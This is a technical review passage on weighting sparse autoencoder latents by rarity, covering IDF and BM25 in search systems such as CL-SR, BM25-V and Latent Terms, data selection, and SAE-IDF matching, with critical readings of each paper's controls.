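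Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using computer code and Wikipedia text. It matched top-k SAEs on reconstruction and beat both the older penalty on total activity and a version with a single target for all latents. Across three seeds, its latents were more reproducible than those of top-k SAEs, but the older penalty's latents were even more reproducible in three of four comparisons. Each comparison covered only about 200 or 33 latents, the 0.3 or 0.05 percent with the strongest or most distinctive activations.

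The experiments also offer some support for keeping common latents. Lowering the highest ceiling to 5 percent made reconstruction worse, and the researchers recommend a value between 10 and 50 percent. Several latents exceeded the ceiling even when it was 10 percent. The method allows this by never lowering a bias below −1. Without that limit, it would keep lowering the bias of a latent for a very common feature until the latent stopped firing.

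In one test, the researchers also scored each latent by how many standard deviations its highest activation stood above its mean. Among latents that are either on or off, the rarest score highest. In practice, the highest-scoring latents tended to fire on about 1 percent of tokens, so the most sharply tuned latents weren't the rarest.

Group Bias Adaptation makes it harder to rank latents by rarity, because a latent's frequency depends partly on its assigned group. Chen and colleagues argue that a feature tends to end up in a group whose target is close to its real frequency. But if a latent in the last group learned a common property, it would miss most of the occurrences, and its low count would reflect the group's frequency ceiling rather than how common the property is.

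### Removing latents for single words

Some latents respond to just one word and its variants, which makes it easy to say what should happen when they are removed. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) surveyed 3.9 million latents from six language models. Such single-token latents are uncommon. By the paper's main definition, the 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small contain 364 of them, about 0.12 percent of the latents in those SAEs, and 91 percent of the 364 are in the first layer.

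The researchers intervened on latents whose direction was much more similar to the model's input vector for one token than to its vector for any other. They ran the models on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and subtracted the latent's contribution wherever it was active. They then measured the change in the logit of the latent's token, which is the token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. For comparison, they also removed the contributions of other latents in the same SAE that had similar activation strengths.

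Removing single-token latents lowered their token's logit significantly more than removing the comparison latents did in 178 of the 208 layers tested. Subtracting any direction that resembles a token should lower that token's logit, so Cho and colleagues repeated the test with comparison latents that resembled a token equally closely. The difference was still significant in eight of nine cases.

"Necessary" is still a strong word for this result, because a lower logit doesn't always change the output much. For 96 to 98 percent of latents in the LlamaScope SAEs, a public collection for Llama models, the token's rank after the removal was no worse than about twice its earlier rank. For Gemma Scope, the figure was 62 to 71 percent on the two Gemma 2 models and 91 percent on Gemma 3 1B. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how the SAEs were trained. But their main results use the LlamaScope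 SAEs only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so differences between the models could also contribute.

The effect of removing latents also depended on their depth. Removing them from late layers lowered the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing them from early layers, but early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much disruption in the layers that followed. A test that measures only the final logit could therefore underrate early latents.

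Single-token latents mostly represent words of middling frequency. About 66.5 percent of them represent tokens between rank 1,000 and rank 10,000 in the vocabulary, compared with a baseline of 26.7 percent. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law in a vocabulary of 50,000, these ranks correspond to frequencies between about 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 114,000. SAE training tends to leave out very rare concepts, which may explain why these latents, though rare, don't represent the rarest words.

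The effect of removal also varies with the kind of word:

| Kind of word | Typical rank in GPT-2 | Mean change in logit | Latents that change it by over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 500–5,000 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 50–500 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 1,200–4,500 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 1,500–6,100 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | varies | −0.033 | 9% |

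If nothing else changes, a drop of 0.220 lowers a token's odds by 20 percent and a drop of 0.063 lowers them by 6 percent. The researchers averaged these drops only over positions where the latent was active. Removing latents for function words such as "the" and "of" had more than three times the effect per firing of removing those for content nouns. Function words are also much more common, so the gap in average effect over all text must be even wider. The groups differ in more than frequency, and the study didn't match latents by how often they fire, so this isn't a clean test of rarity. The minimum of five active positions also excluded latents that fired on fewer than about one token in 105,000, the ones a ranking by rarity would put first.

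## Search and data-selection experiments that weight features by rarity

Researchers weighted visual detectors by rarity long before SAEs. In *Video Google*, Sivic and Zisserman (2003) built a search engine for feature films. A user outlined an object in one frame, and the system returned a ranked list of frames and shots that showed it. The system described small regions of each frame with lists of numbers that change little with viewpoint and lighting, then replaced each list with the nearest entry in a fixed set. Each entry, later known as a visual word, represented a cluster of similar-looking regions. An index recorded which frames contained each visual word, as a text search engine does for ordinary words. According to Han and colleagues, such systems scored images with TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count in an image by its IDF.

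Sivic and Zisserman also tracked regions through each shot and rejected unstable ones. This matters when rare words get more weight, because a region that appears by accident in a single frame would otherwise look like a rare and valuable word.

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 use SAE latents instead of the clusters. Each paper compares its weighted score with an unweighted one, but no comparison removes only IDF.

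### CL-SR: searching web passages

Park and colleagues trained SAEs on vectors from SimLM, a search model that turns each query and each passage into a vector of 768 numbers and ranks passages by how well their vectors match the query's. The SAEs had 24,576 latents, and the training vectors came from 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries in MS MARCO, a standard test collection for search. Their system, Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval (CL-SR), indexes only the strongest latents of each passage, up to 24 in its small version and 65 in its large one. To score a passage, it takes each latent that the query and passage share, puts both activations through a curve that levels off like the one in BM25, multiplies them by the latent's IDF, and adds up the results.

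The main measure is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR@10. A query scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/10, with 0 for anything lower. Over 6,980 queries, BM25 on words averages 0.183, the large version of CL-SR 0.368, and SimLM 0.411. SPLADE, a neural method that learns weights for the words in a passage and for related words it doesn't contain, averages 0.340. Weighted latents therefore score about twice as high as BM25 on words, but about a tenth lower than SimLM.

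Nearly all of that loss seems to come from the SAE rather than the scoring. Park and colleagues also rebuilt each vector from its latents and searched with the rebuilt vectors in the ordinary way. In the table, k is the average number of active latents during training.

| What the search compares | MRR@10, k = 32 | MRR@10, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt vectors | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| Latents, plain dot product | 0.274 | 0.316 |
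| Latents, CL-SR's weighted score | 0.343 | 0.368 |

The plain dot product takes each latent that fires for both the query and the passage, multiplies its two activations, and adds the results. It does worse than the rebuilt vectors, partly because it ignores similarities between different latents. The match between two rebuilt vectors includes a term for every pair of query and passage latents, weighted by how similar their directions are, so a query latent for income and a passage latent for salaries can add to the match. CL-SR's weighted score also ignores these similarities but makes up for the loss in other ways.

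The plain dot product lacks the levelling-off curves and the length correction as well as IDF, so the gap between the last two rows may not be due to IDF alone, although Park and colleagues present it as the effect of IDF. The passage about prices in the 1960s shows how much the curves can affect scores. Suppose a query and a passage of average length both have that passage's activations of 4.943 for the generic latent about definitions and 0.903 for the latent about 1960.

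| Scoring | Generic latent adds | 1960 latent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 24.4 | 0.8 |
| With the levelling-off curves | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| With the curves and IDF | 0.0 | 5.7 |

With the constants chosen for this SAE, the curves alone cut the generic latent's advantage from a factor of 30 to less than 4. IDF is still needed to put the 1960 latent ahead, but it may account for only part of the improvement in search results.

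The comparison also favors CL-SR because the researchers tuned its three constants on the same MS MARCO queries they evaluated it on, while a dot product has nothing to tune. The gain holds up on two smaller sets of queries that they didn't use for tuning. The large version's NDCG@10, which rises as relevant passages rank higher in the top ten, to a maximum of 1, was 0.686 and 0.634 on these sets, compared with 0.587 and 0.562 for the dot product.

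CL-SR scores latents with a formula that includes IDF. Han and colleagues and Clavié and colleagues both describe the score as a plain dot product or inner product, but that is the version Park and colleagues tested for comparison.

BM25 on words fails to place the right passage among its first thousand results for 988 of the queries. On these, the large version of CL-SR scores 0.143, compared with 0.106 for SPLADE and 0.185 for SimLM. This supports the claim that latents can connect texts with different wording. The paper gives no unweighted score for these queries, so the result doesn't show whether weighting latents by rarity helped.

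### Can people read the weighted latents?

Park and colleagues used IDF for explanation as well as search. Six graduate students in machine learning saw written descriptions of a passage's latents, with their IDF-weighted activations, and tried to identify the passage among ten candidates. They were right for 94.3 percent of 600 passages, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The nine wrong candidates were random passages, so knowing the general subject would often have been enough to choose correctly. In a harder test, the students saw the weighted latents of a query and two passages and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher. They were right in 90 to 94 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

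Neither test included a group that saw unweighted activations, so the results show that people can use the weighted lists, but not how much the weighting helped. It probably helped somewhat, since a generic latent could top the unweighted list for other passages as well as the 1960s one. The researchers observe that high-frequency latents tend to be abstract and harder to interpret.

The SAE that gives the best search results has less readable latents. In another test, a language model tried to pick out the one passage in ten that didn't strongly activate a latent. It succeeded 86 percent of the time with k = 32 and 76 percent with k = 128. With the 768 raw coordinates of SimLM's vectors, it succeeded 46 percent of the time, so the SAE made a large difference to readability before any weighting by rarity.

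### BM25-V: searching photographs

Han and colleagues trained an SAE on representations of ImageNet photo patches from an image model called SigLIP2. Without retraining the SAE, they used its latents to search seven other collections for pictures of the same class as a query picture. Their system, BM25-V, adds up each latent's activations over a picture, keeps the 16 latents with the largest sums and applies BM25. The table shows the share of queries whose top result had the right class. In the last column, BM25-V selects 200 candidates and SigLIP2's own vectors rank them.

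| Collection | Classes | BM25-V | SigLIP2 vectors | BM25-V, then vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.755 |
| Cars | 196 | 0.715 | 0.922 | 0.918 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 0.523 | 0.707 | 0.704 |
| Pets | 37 | 0.771 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Flowers | 102 | 0.954 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Textures | 47 | 0.747 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
| Food | 101 | 0.865 | 0.954 | 0.950 |

On its own, BM25-V nearly matches the original vectors for textures but is far behind for birds. It is meant to narrow down the candidates, which are then reranked using the vectors. With reranking, the average accuracy is 0.857, compared with 0.859 for the vectors alone, and the system no longer has to compare the query's vector with every picture in the collection. The index takes only 96 bytes per picture, though the vectors needed for reranking take far more.

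BM25-V's 200 candidates include at least one picture of the right class for at least 99.3 percent of queries in every collection. This is easy in some collections. With 37 equally common breeds of pet, 200 pictures drawn at random would include the right breed about 99.6 percent of the time. With 200 equally common species of bird, they would include the right species about 63 percent of the time, so the bird collection is a much better test.

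### The Zipf-like curve of visual words

Han and colleagues obtained their exponents of 1.20 to 2.32 by plotting document frequency against rank on logarithmic scales, where a power law gives a straight line, and fitting a line for each collection. The lines accounted for 92 to 97 percent of the variation. In each collection, fewer than 2 percent of the live latents fired in more than half of the pictures, and at least 96 percent had an IDF above 2, meaning they fired in fewer than about 14 percent of the pictures.

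A good fit on logarithmic scales is only weak evidence for a power law, because several other uneven distributions also look nearly straight there. But the weighting only requires document frequencies that vary a lot, as these clearly do.

A more important caveat is that these counts come after each picture is cut to 16 latents. Before the cut, an average picture activates about 17 percent of the dictionary, so the average latent has a document frequency of about 17 percent. After the cut, only 527 to 3,240 latents are still used, depending on the collection. Dividing 16 by these numbers gives an average document frequency between 0.5 and 3 percent. The steep curves describe only these remaining latents, and the unfiltered latents may be distributed quite differently.

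### Does the weighting help BM25-V?

The weighting makes little difference in the configuration that Han and colleagues recommend. They scored the same 16 latents per picture with BM25 and with a plain dot product, and the accuracy of the top result differed by no more than 2 percent on most of the seven collections. They still chose BM25, partly because it works with existing search software.

They explain the near-tie by saying that the cut to 16 latents already removes the common latents that IDF would discount. This is doubtful because the cut keeps the latents with the largest sums, and a latent that responds to background texture all over a picture should have a large sum. Some latents also still fire in more than half of the pictures after the cut. These common latents may instead be about equally strong in every picture. They would then add about the same amount to every score under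 a dot product, which would leave the order unchanged and give IDF little to correct.

As evidence that Zipf-like frequencies matter, Han and colleagues report that their search's accuracy collapses when too many latents are active. On the birds, accuracy was 0.508 with 16 latents per patch, 0.483 with 32, 0.396 with 64 and 0.038 with 128. Guessing would score 0.005. They attribute the collapse to IDFs close to zero.

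This experiment used a dictionary of 4,608 latents, a quarter the size of the main one. It also seems to have left out the cut to 16 latents per picture, because its index takes 35.8 megabytes for about 6,000 pictures, about 60 times what the cut would allow. If a stored entry takes 6 to 8 bytes, the index sizes suggest that the average picture activated 16 to 22 percent of the dictionary with 16 latents per patch, and 64 to 85 percent with 128.

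IDF can't distinguish latents very well when document frequencies are that high. But BM25 may be equally responsible for the collapse because its scores level off as activations grow. A latent's activations add up over as many as 729 patches, and for large sums the score depends on little more than whether the latent is present, which barely helps tell pictures apart when most latents are present in all of them. A dot product would still reflect differences in strength, so scoring the same 128-latent codes that way could show whether BM25 caused the collapse or the codes themselves had become useless. The experiment used only BM25.

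### Latent Terms: searching with token-level latents

Clavié and colleagues released a similar system for text, Latent Terms, in May 2026. It takes the vector that an existing search model's last layer produces for each token, and an SAE with 32,768 latents turns each vector into 16 active latents. It then adds up each latent's activations over the document, takes the square root of the sum, and applies BM25.

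The researchers trained their SAEs on general web text rather than the test collections, whereas CL-SR trained its SAE on the same passages it later searched. For each model, they trained five SAEs from different seeds and averaged the results, so the figures don't depend on one seed.

The experiments used three search models on BEIR, a set of 15 search collections on subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. Contriever and Nomic normally combine their token vectors into one vector per text. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a separate vector for each token and matches each query token with the most similar token in the document. The experiments also included BERT, a general language model with no training for search. The scores are average NDCG@10.

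| Model | Its usual scoring | Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT | not tested | 0.245 |

BM25 on words scores 0.419, and the newest version of SPLADE tested scores 0.502. The poor result for BERT shows that combining an SAE with a rarity weighting works well only if the underlying model has learned something useful for search.

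About 70 percent of Contriever's total gain comes from three of the 15 collections. Contriever was unusually weak on two of these, scoring 0.448 on Covid-19 research and 0.153 on debating arguments, while BM25 on words scored 0.680 and 0.667. Latent Terms raised Contriever's scores to 0.709 and 0.357, so part of its average gain probably comes from restoring the kind of word matching that a single vector does badly.

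Latent Terms' small gain with Nomic depends on tuning the BM25 constants separately for each collection, as in the main results. With fixed constants, reported for 14 of the 15 collections, its average falls from 0.536 to 0.527, slightly below the 0.530 that Nomic's usual scoring with its own vectors achieves on the same 14.

### The LIMIT benchmark

The largest gains are on LIMIT, a benchmark that is easy for word-matching methods but designed to be hard for models that represent each text as a single vector. The table shows the share of relevant documents each method finds in its first 20 and first 1,000 results.

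| Method | First 20 | First 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 66.5% | 94.4% |
| Contriever, usual scoring | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| Contriever, Latent Terms | 51.0% | 92.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, usual scoring | 85.7% | 88.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, Latent Terms | 83.2% | 97.8% |

In the first 20 results, Latent Terms finds about 19 times as many relevant documents as Contriever's usual scoring. Contriever's token vectors must therefore contain a lot of information that the search doesn't get from its single vector per text.

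Most of this improvement may have nothing to do with rarity. Latent Terms uses each token's vector separately, whereas Contriever's usual scoring uses only a single combined vector. GTE-ModernColBERT also works token by token, and it outperforms Latent Terms in the first 20 results without any SAE or IDF. Comparing Latent Terms with a dot product over the same latents would show how much the weighting adds on LIMIT, but Clavié and colleagues report that comparison only for part of BEIR.

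### Why BM25 helps these latents and hurts SPLADE

The researchers scored both Latent Terms and SPLADE in two ways on five BEIR collections. Latent Terms used Nomic's vectors, and the figures are again average NDCG@10.

| Method | Dot product | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Terms | 0.381 | 0.582 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.568 | 0.455 |

BM25 improves Latent Terms by half and makes SPLADE a fifth worse. Clavié and colleagues explain this by the two vocabularies' different frequency distributions. Over the whole of MS MARCO, the latents' frequencies form a roughly Zipf-like curve. A group at the top fires in nearly every document, and the frequencies of the rest fall less steeply than those of ordinary words. SPLADE's vocabulary has no such group, and its training includes a penalty that discourages one. BM25 is suited to vocabularies that have one.

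A more direct explanation is that the two models have different training goals. SPLADE is trained to make the dot product rank relevant documents first, so words that do little to indicate relevance should already have low weights. Multiplying by IDF discounts common words a second time, and the levelling-off curve flattens differences in weight that SPLADE learned for ranking. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct vectors, so it gives a latent a high activation if the latent's direction makes up a large part of the vector, even if the same is true of every other document. IDF adds information about the latent's usefulness for search, which SAE training doesn't take into account.

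This explanation suggests that learned weights could replace IDF for latents too. Clavié and colleagues mention SPLARE, another 2026 system, which uses SAE latents as the vocabulary for SPLADE-style training. It performed moderately but consistently better than the same training with the model's original vocabulary.

The effect of BM25 also varies between collections. It raises the score of Latent Terms from 0.372 to 0.732 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, but only from 0.747 to 0.783 on the Covid-19 collection. As with CL-SR, switching from a dot product to BM25 changes IDF, the levelling-off curve and the length correction together.

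These results can't settle whether weighting matters more when a system keeps more latents per item, because they conflict and the systems use different models and data. BM25-V keeps 16 latents per picture and gains almost nothing from weighting, while Latent Terms keeps every latent that fires and gains a lot. But the small version of CL-SR, with at most 24 latents per passage, gains more from the weighted score than the large version with 65.

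### What the common latents contribute

In a separate test on MS MARCO, Clavié and colleagues deleted the most common latents and kept BM25 for the rest. NDCG@10 was 0.410 with the whole vocabulary. It fell only to 0.405 when they deleted the most common 1 percent (327 latents), but fell to 0.390 when they deleted 5 percent and 0.376 when they deleted 10 percent. The most common 1 percent are therefore nearly useless for search, while many of the moderately common latents are useful. This supports Spärck Jones's choice to discount common terms instead of deleting them.

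The small loss at 1 percent is slightly puzzling, because the paper's IDF formula gives very common latents negative weights. If the 327 latents are the ones that fire almost everywhere, deleting them should remove a source of error and improve the search. Either the software used a version of the formula without negative weights, as many BM25 programs do, or the negative weights do less harm than expected.

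The researchers also had a language model label each latent by what it responds to. About a third respond to a particular word, a tenth to close synonyms or paraphrases, and the majority to a broad topic such as archaeology or software development. The researchers reviewed 500 of the labels and agreed with all 500. They didn't break the labels down by document frequency, so it's unclear from the labels whether the latents with the highest IDF tend to respond to single words or to topics.

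### Choosing training examples by their rare latents

Rarity weights can also rank a network's training examples. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) use them to shorten the training of image classifiers. Training normally makes many passes, called epochs, through the whole dataset. Their method trains on only a share of the examples in each epoch, such as 70 percent, and selects again for the next.

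To score each picture, they pass it through CLIP, an existing image model, and then through an SAE. A latent's rarity is 1 divided by the number of pictures that activate it, and a picture's rarity score is the sum of the rarities of its active latents. For example, a latent that only one picture activates adds 1 to that picture's score, while a latent that 500 pictures activate adds 0.002 to each of their scores.

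The score has no logarithm, so it favors rare latents much more strongly than IDF does. A latent that fires on 10 pictures counts 50 times as much as one that fires on 500, but in a dataset of 10,000 pictures its IDF would be only 2.3 times as high. A few very rare latents can therefore determine a picture's score, and their counts are the least reliable. In the SAE, 5,768 latents fire on at least one cat picture in CIFAR-10, and most of them fire on only a few.

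Among pictures of bicycles, the highest rarity scores went to partly hidden bicycles, bicycles with riders, blurred photographs and complicated backgrounds. The researchers consider these valuable borderline cases. Some may be, but a blurred photograph could also just be a poor example, and counting rare latents doesn't distinguish valuable examples from poor ones.

The method combines rarity with two other terms. A representativeness score counts how many of the dataset's most common latents a picture activates, giving less weight to latents that fire in many classes. Early epochs rely mostly on this score, and later ones give more weight to rarity. A reuse penalty subtracts 0.2 × log(1 + number of times selected). After rescaling, the other two scores run from 0 to 1 and average about 0.2, so the 0.14 points a picture loses after its first selection can easily drop it below many unused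 pictures.

Zhou and colleagues removed each part in turn on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a 50-layer network.

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| All training data in every epoch | 79.1% |
| Full selection method | 79.1% |
| Without the rarity score | 77.2% |
| Without the representativeness score | 78.1% |
| Without the reuse penalty | 76.4% |
| Reuse penalty alone | 78.1% |

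Rarity seems to help only by balancing the preference for common latents. Removing the rarity score lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, but the reuse penalty alone reaches 78.1 percent without using any latents. Adding the rarity score and the schedule to the penalty leaves accuracy at 78.1 percent, so rarity adds nothing measurable to a rule that rotates through the data. Adding the representativeness score and the schedule instead lowers accuracy to 77.2 percent. The ablation gives one figure per version with no measure of variation, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not mean much.

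The advantage over random selection is also small. On the same network and dataset, two baselines that draw a new random 70 percent of the data in each epoch reached 78.4 and 75.3 percent. The full method reached 79.1 percent, but it trains on all the data for the last 15 percent of epochs. Without that final phase, it reached 78.3 percent, about the same as the better baseline. The paper doesn't make clear whether the baselines also had such a phase.

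## Separating the effect of the weighting from the effect of the dictionary

Switching on the weighted score in CL-SR, BM25-V or Latent Terms changes several things besides IDF, and all three systems start from learned latents. Measuring what IDF and the learned dictionary each contribute requires scoring both learned and unlearned directions, with and without IDF. Yang and colleagues published such a comparison in October 2026. Long before that, researchers in image search and word vectors had tried discounting common activity without a learned dictionary.

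### An IDF-like weight for raw channels

Kalantidis, Mellina and Osindero (2015), in *Cross-dimensional Weighting for Aggregated Deep Convolutional Features*, turned each photograph into a single vector for image search. They took a late layer of an image classifier called VGG16 and added up each of its 512 channels over all places in the picture. A channel that responds all over the picture, to brickwork for example, dominates such a sum, so they multiplied each channel by

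weight = log(ΣQ / Q)

where Q is the share of places in the picture where the channel is active, and ΣQ is the total of these shares over all channels. (A small constant in the full formula prevents division by zero.)

This weight resembles IDF but counts places within one picture rather than pictures in a collection. A channel that fires on one small patch of every picture therefore always gets a high weight, even though it doesn't help tell the pictures apart and its IDF would be zero. The weight is also milder than IDF. If the average channel is active in 20 percent of places, ΣQ is 102.4. A channel active everywhere then has a weight of 4.6 and one active in 1 percent of places has a weight of 9.2, whereas log(1/Q) would give 0 and 4.6.

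The system also gave more weight to places in an image where many channels respond strongly. The table shows its mean average precision on photographs of Paris landmarks. This score rises to 1 as the right pictures move to the top of the ranking.

| Length of the final vector | No weighting | Both weightings |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.786 | 0.797 |
| 256 | 0.739 | 0.765 |
| 128 | 0.699 | 0.746 |

The gain is largest for short vectors, but the channel weight probably contributes little to that. In a separate test of each part, the version with only the channel weight lost more accuracy than the others as the vectors became shorter. Kalantidis and colleagues suggest this is because they calculate the weights over all the channels, and shortening the vectors then discards many of those channels.

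Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) objected in *Adaptive Co-weighting Deep Convolutional Features For Object Retrieval* that counting the places where a channel is active ignores how strongly it responds. They based the weight on total activation instead, which improved search on photographs of Oxford buildings.

These results are old and offer little evidence about fully distributed activity. Channels in a late layer of an image classifier are often exactly zero, and some have a recognisable trigger, like the unit for beds that Zhou and colleagues removed. Activations in a language model's residual stream are almost never zero, so we can't count how often they fire in the same way.

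### Removing what all vectors share

For vectors of that kind, the usual counterpart of IDF is removing the directions that all the vectors share. Suppose two vectors each consist of the same shared part of length m and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Their cosine similarity is m²/(m² + 1), which is 0.8 for m = 2 even though their individual parts are unrelated. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found a median similarity of 0.833 between the vectors of two arbitrary papers, which in this simple model would make the shared part about 2.2 times as long as the individual parts. Subtracting the average vector, deleting the direction of greatest remaining variation and rescaling the coordinates reduced the median to −0.010.

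Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, introduced a version of this for word vectors, subtracting the average and deleting the top few directions, about one for every hundred coordinates. The deleted directions encode word frequency to a significant degree, which connects the method to IDF. For sentences represented by averages of word vectors, the correction improved similarity scores by 4 percent on average over 21 datasets.

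Deleting a direction is cruder than weighting by IDF. It requires no definition of "active" and no document counts, but it removes everything along the direction, including any meaning needed to match items.

### How SAE-IDF matches items

Yang and colleagues want to merge bodies of knowledge that people have written in different formats. The same theorem can appear in Lean 4 and in Metamath, two programs for checking proofs, in notations that look nothing alike. One database of facts has a class called "trainstation" and another has "RailwayStation". Two tables can hold the same data under different column names. Their method, SAE-IDF, takes an item from one system and ranks the candidates from the other:

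1. A language model reads the item in its own context, such as a list of stations followed by the class name, or a column name followed by 16 of its values.
2. An SAE encodes the activations on the item's own tokens. For a theorem or a program, these are all the tokens.
3. The method averages the sparse codes over the tokens, and over the contexts if there are several.
4. It multiplies each latent's average by the latent's IDF, counting the items in which the latent fires.
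5. It ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity of their weighted codes.

Encoding before averaging matters because a latent fires only when its score exceeds a threshold. If a latent with a threshold of 2 scores 10 on one token and 0 on nine others, averaging the activations first lowers its score to about 1, and it doesn't fire. The researchers tried averaging first and dropped it.

In the train station example, two latents for railroads and stations account for 93 percent of the similarity with the right class. With the model's raw activations, that class ranked fifth and a class for automobile engines ranked first.

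### Learned and random directions, with and without IDF

The main experiments use layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with 131,072 latents. The random dictionary replaces the SAE's encoder with random directions and uses a threshold that keeps about the same average number of latents active. Everything else stayed the same. The scores here are mean reciprocal ranks without a cutoff at the tenth result.

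| Task | Raw activations | Random, no IDF | Random, IDF | SAE, no IDF | SAE, IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.156 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light, another proof checker | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Table columns | 0.766 | 0.654 | 0.647 | 0.685 | 0.856 |
| Classes in two databases (NELL to DBpedia) | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
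| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.482 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.454 | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

On Metamath, IDF lowers the random dictionary's score by 0.010 and raises the SAE's by 0.566. Without IDF, the learned directions do worse on this task than the random ones. So neither the learned dictionary nor the weighting helps on its own here, and nearly all of the benefit comes from combining them. IDF helps the random dictionary on only one task in the table, the Chinese terms, where it raises the score by 0.051, compared with 0.350 for the SAE.

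This is cleaner evidence for IDF than the search experiments provide, because the last two columns differ in nothing else.

The random dictionary is only an approximate control. It averaged 123 active latents per token, close to the SAE's 128 on the same tokens, but its median was only 50, and 11 percent of its latents never fired on the sample used to set the threshold. It also used one threshold for all latents, while the SAE learned a separate one for each. A better-tuned random dictionary might score higher.

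*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder keeps its random starting values and only the rest is trained. On classification tasks that used five latents each, these SAEs did only 3 to 8 percent worse than fully trained ones. Yang and colleagues didn't test partly random SAEs, so their result shows that matching needs some learning in the dictionary, but not how much.

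The SAE's settings matter less. Across 39 combinations of model, layer, dictionary size and L0, SAE-IDF beat the raw activations and the unweighted code on both HOL Light and Metamath. With 131,072 latents, its HOL Light score stayed between 0.89 and 0.91 as L0 rose from 11 to 276. BM25-V's performance collapsed when it kept too many latents per patch, but its limit was 128 of 4,608 latents, or 2.8 percent of the dictionary, compared with 0.2 percent for 276 of 131,072.

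### IDF and other corrections on raw activations

The random dictionary still turns activity into a sparse code. Yang and colleagues also tested whether simpler corrections to the raw activations could work as well as SAE-IDF. They wrote down in advance that they would give up their claim if any one correction tied with SAE-IDF on at least half of 16 comparisons.

| Correction | Metamath | HOL Light | Table columns | NELL to DBpedia | Chinese to English |
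|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0.539 | 0.766 | 0.931 | 0.650 |
| Remove average and top direction | 0.151 | 0.531 | 0.761 | 0.957 | 0.760 |
| Remove top 36 directions | 0.401 | 0.728 | 0.548 | 0.973 | 0.250 |
| Standardize | 0.257 | 0.707 | 0.529 | 0.923 | 0.714 |
| Standardize, then IDF on all coordinates | 0.251 | 0.706 | 0.485 | 0.923 | 0.710 |
| Standardize, then IDF on active ones only | 0.235 | 0.605 | 0.391 | 0.925 | 0.582 |
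| Whiten | 0.465 | 0.786 | 0.503 | 0.989 | 0.136 |
| SAE-IDF, for comparison | 0.661 | 0.898 | 0.856 | 0.976 | 0.754 |

Standardizing gives each of the 3,584 coordinates the same average and spread. IDF also requires a definition of "active", so the researchers treated the 114 largest coordinates of each item as active, matching the SAE's L0. They then calculated IDF from how many items each coordinate was active in, and weighted either all the coordinates or only the active ones.

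In this test, the most direct one of IDF on distributed activity, IDF adds nothing to standardizing on any of the tasks. The likely reason is that standardized coordinates all rank in an item's top 114 about equally often, in around 114/3,584, or 3.2 percent, of items. Their IDFs are therefore all close to 3.4, and multiplying every coordinate by nearly the same number hardly changes a cosine. Each coordinate mixes many properties, so the counts don't reflect which properties are rare.

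Whitening standardizes the coordinates and also removes the correlations between them, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) shows that this thoroughly eliminates shared directions, reducing the average similarity between random vectors to between 0.001 and 0.040 in seven embedding models. On the matching tasks, whitening is the strongest correction for formal mathematics, slightly beats SAE-IDF on NELL to DBpedia, and ties with it on another pair of databases. But with whitening, matching Chinese and English terms almost completely fails.

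Removing 36 directions, about one per hundred coordinates, has the same effect on those terms, but removing only the top one works as well as SAE-IDF. Some of the other 35 directions presumably carried the meaning that connects a Chinese term to its English counterpart. IDF avoids this damage because it can discount a common latent without affecting a rare one.

No correction came close to meeting the researchers' condition for giving up their claim. The comparison on table columns is a little uneven, because the researchers fitted the corrections to the columns of all the tables together but calculated SAE-IDF's weights separately for each pair of tables.

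### Which latents carry a match

A cosine similarity is a sum with one term per latent, so one can calculate each latent's share of a match. Yang and colleagues did this for 2,315 matches that SAE-IDF got right. They took each latent's firing frequency from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Without IDF, latents that fire on more than 1 percent of Pile tokens supplied 56 to 91 percent of the similarity, depending on the task. With IDF, they supplied 0 to 6 percent.

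One latent, described as "mathematical or programming notation", fires on 99 percent of Pile tokens. It was among the five largest contributors in 99 percent of the matches without IDF and in none when IDF was used.

The formula itself causes part of the drop. But it doesn't guarantee that the remaining latents identify the right candidate, and the scores above show that they do so often only if the dictionary is learned.

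The remaining latents aren't always the rarest. For knowledge-graph classes, latents that fire on less than 0.1 percent of Pile tokens supply 93 to 94 percent of the weighted similarity, and one latent is typically enough to supply half of it. For formal mathematics, latents this rare supply only 30 to 32 percent, and about two thirds comes from latents that fire on between 0.1 and 1 percent of tokens. It typically takes 15 to 21 latents to supply half of the similarity for formal mathematics.

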